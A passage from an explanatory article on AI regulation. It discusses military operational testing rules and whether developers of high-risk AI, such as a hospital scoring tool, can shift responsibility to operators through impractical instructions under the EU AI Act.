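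A separate US law defines operational testing as field testing under realistic combat conditions to find out whether equipment is effective and suitable for "typical military users". Major programmes can't move beyond low-rate production without this testing, and computer simulation alone doesn't meet the requirement. A golden crew would be hard to reconcile with the law's definition, and guidance from 2024 also calls for representative crews. Defense Department Manual 5000.101, also from 2024, deals specifically with operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

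These rules leave gaps. The directive applies to weapons, so it doesn't cover software that summarises intelligence reports, and a small software purchase may not count as a major programme. Operational testers judge the system as a whole, so a system with a poor manual might pass if its crew is skilled. In May 2025, the Secretary of Defense ordered the office that oversees operational testing to shrink to 46 staff, which may reduce how closely it can check the services' work.

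### Do such rules shift responsibility to operators?

Developers can use instructions to pass on responsibility as well as information. Suppose the hospital tool's manual says: "Clinicians must verify every score before relying on it." According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the hospital has to take measures to ensure that its staff follow the instructions. With four scores an hour for each patient, a ward with 30 patients gets

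30 × 4 × 8 = 960

scores in an eight-hour shift. At one minute each, checking them would take 16 hours. Nobody can follow the instruction, but after a death the developer could say that the hospital had ignored it.

The rule on automation bias carries a similar risk. Article 14 requires developers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely too much on the system. A sentence in the manual could make nurses aware of this tendency, but the Ohio State experiment suggests they might still not recognise which score is wrong.

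But hospitals can't act responsibly without information from the developer. A hospital has to know about the beta-blocker problem before it can tell its nurses to keep checking those patients. Hospitals also control things that developers don't, such as staffing and the escalation procedure, and it is reasonable to hold them responsible for these. Article 26 requires deployers to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Following the manual doesn't excuse a hospital that has reason to think doing so may create a serious risk. It has to stop using the tool and inform the developer and the authorities.

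The law also limits how much responsibility a developer can pass on. Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires developers to reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and to use information and training to address the risks that remain. Under the Product Liability Directive, a mistake by a third party, such as the hospital, doesn't reduce the developer's liability to an injured patient. A developer that could have renamed the "Acknowledge" button therefore can't meet its legal duty by adding a warning instead, but this protection depends on whether regulators and courts find out that a better design was feasible.

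Developers may lack the information that deployers need. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank on a hypothetical recruitment system built on another company's general-purpose model. The company that builds the recruitment system must meet the high-risk requirements, but the model's supplier may not give it the technical details it needs to do so. Recruiters may then struggle to oversee the system. The researchers offer questions to help developers collect the evidence and identify what is missing, though the supplier could still withhold it. They have not yet evaluated the questions empirically.

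The view that these rules shift responsibility is therefore most convincing where an instruction serves as a safeguard and nobody has checked that operators can follow it. A regulator could require test results for every such instruction. The developer of the hospital tool would have to show that nurses with a normal number of patients can verify every score, and one simulated shift would be enough to show that they can't. The developer would then have to change the design or replace the instruction with one that nurses have time to follow, such as checking the blood pressure of patients on beta-blockers every two hours.
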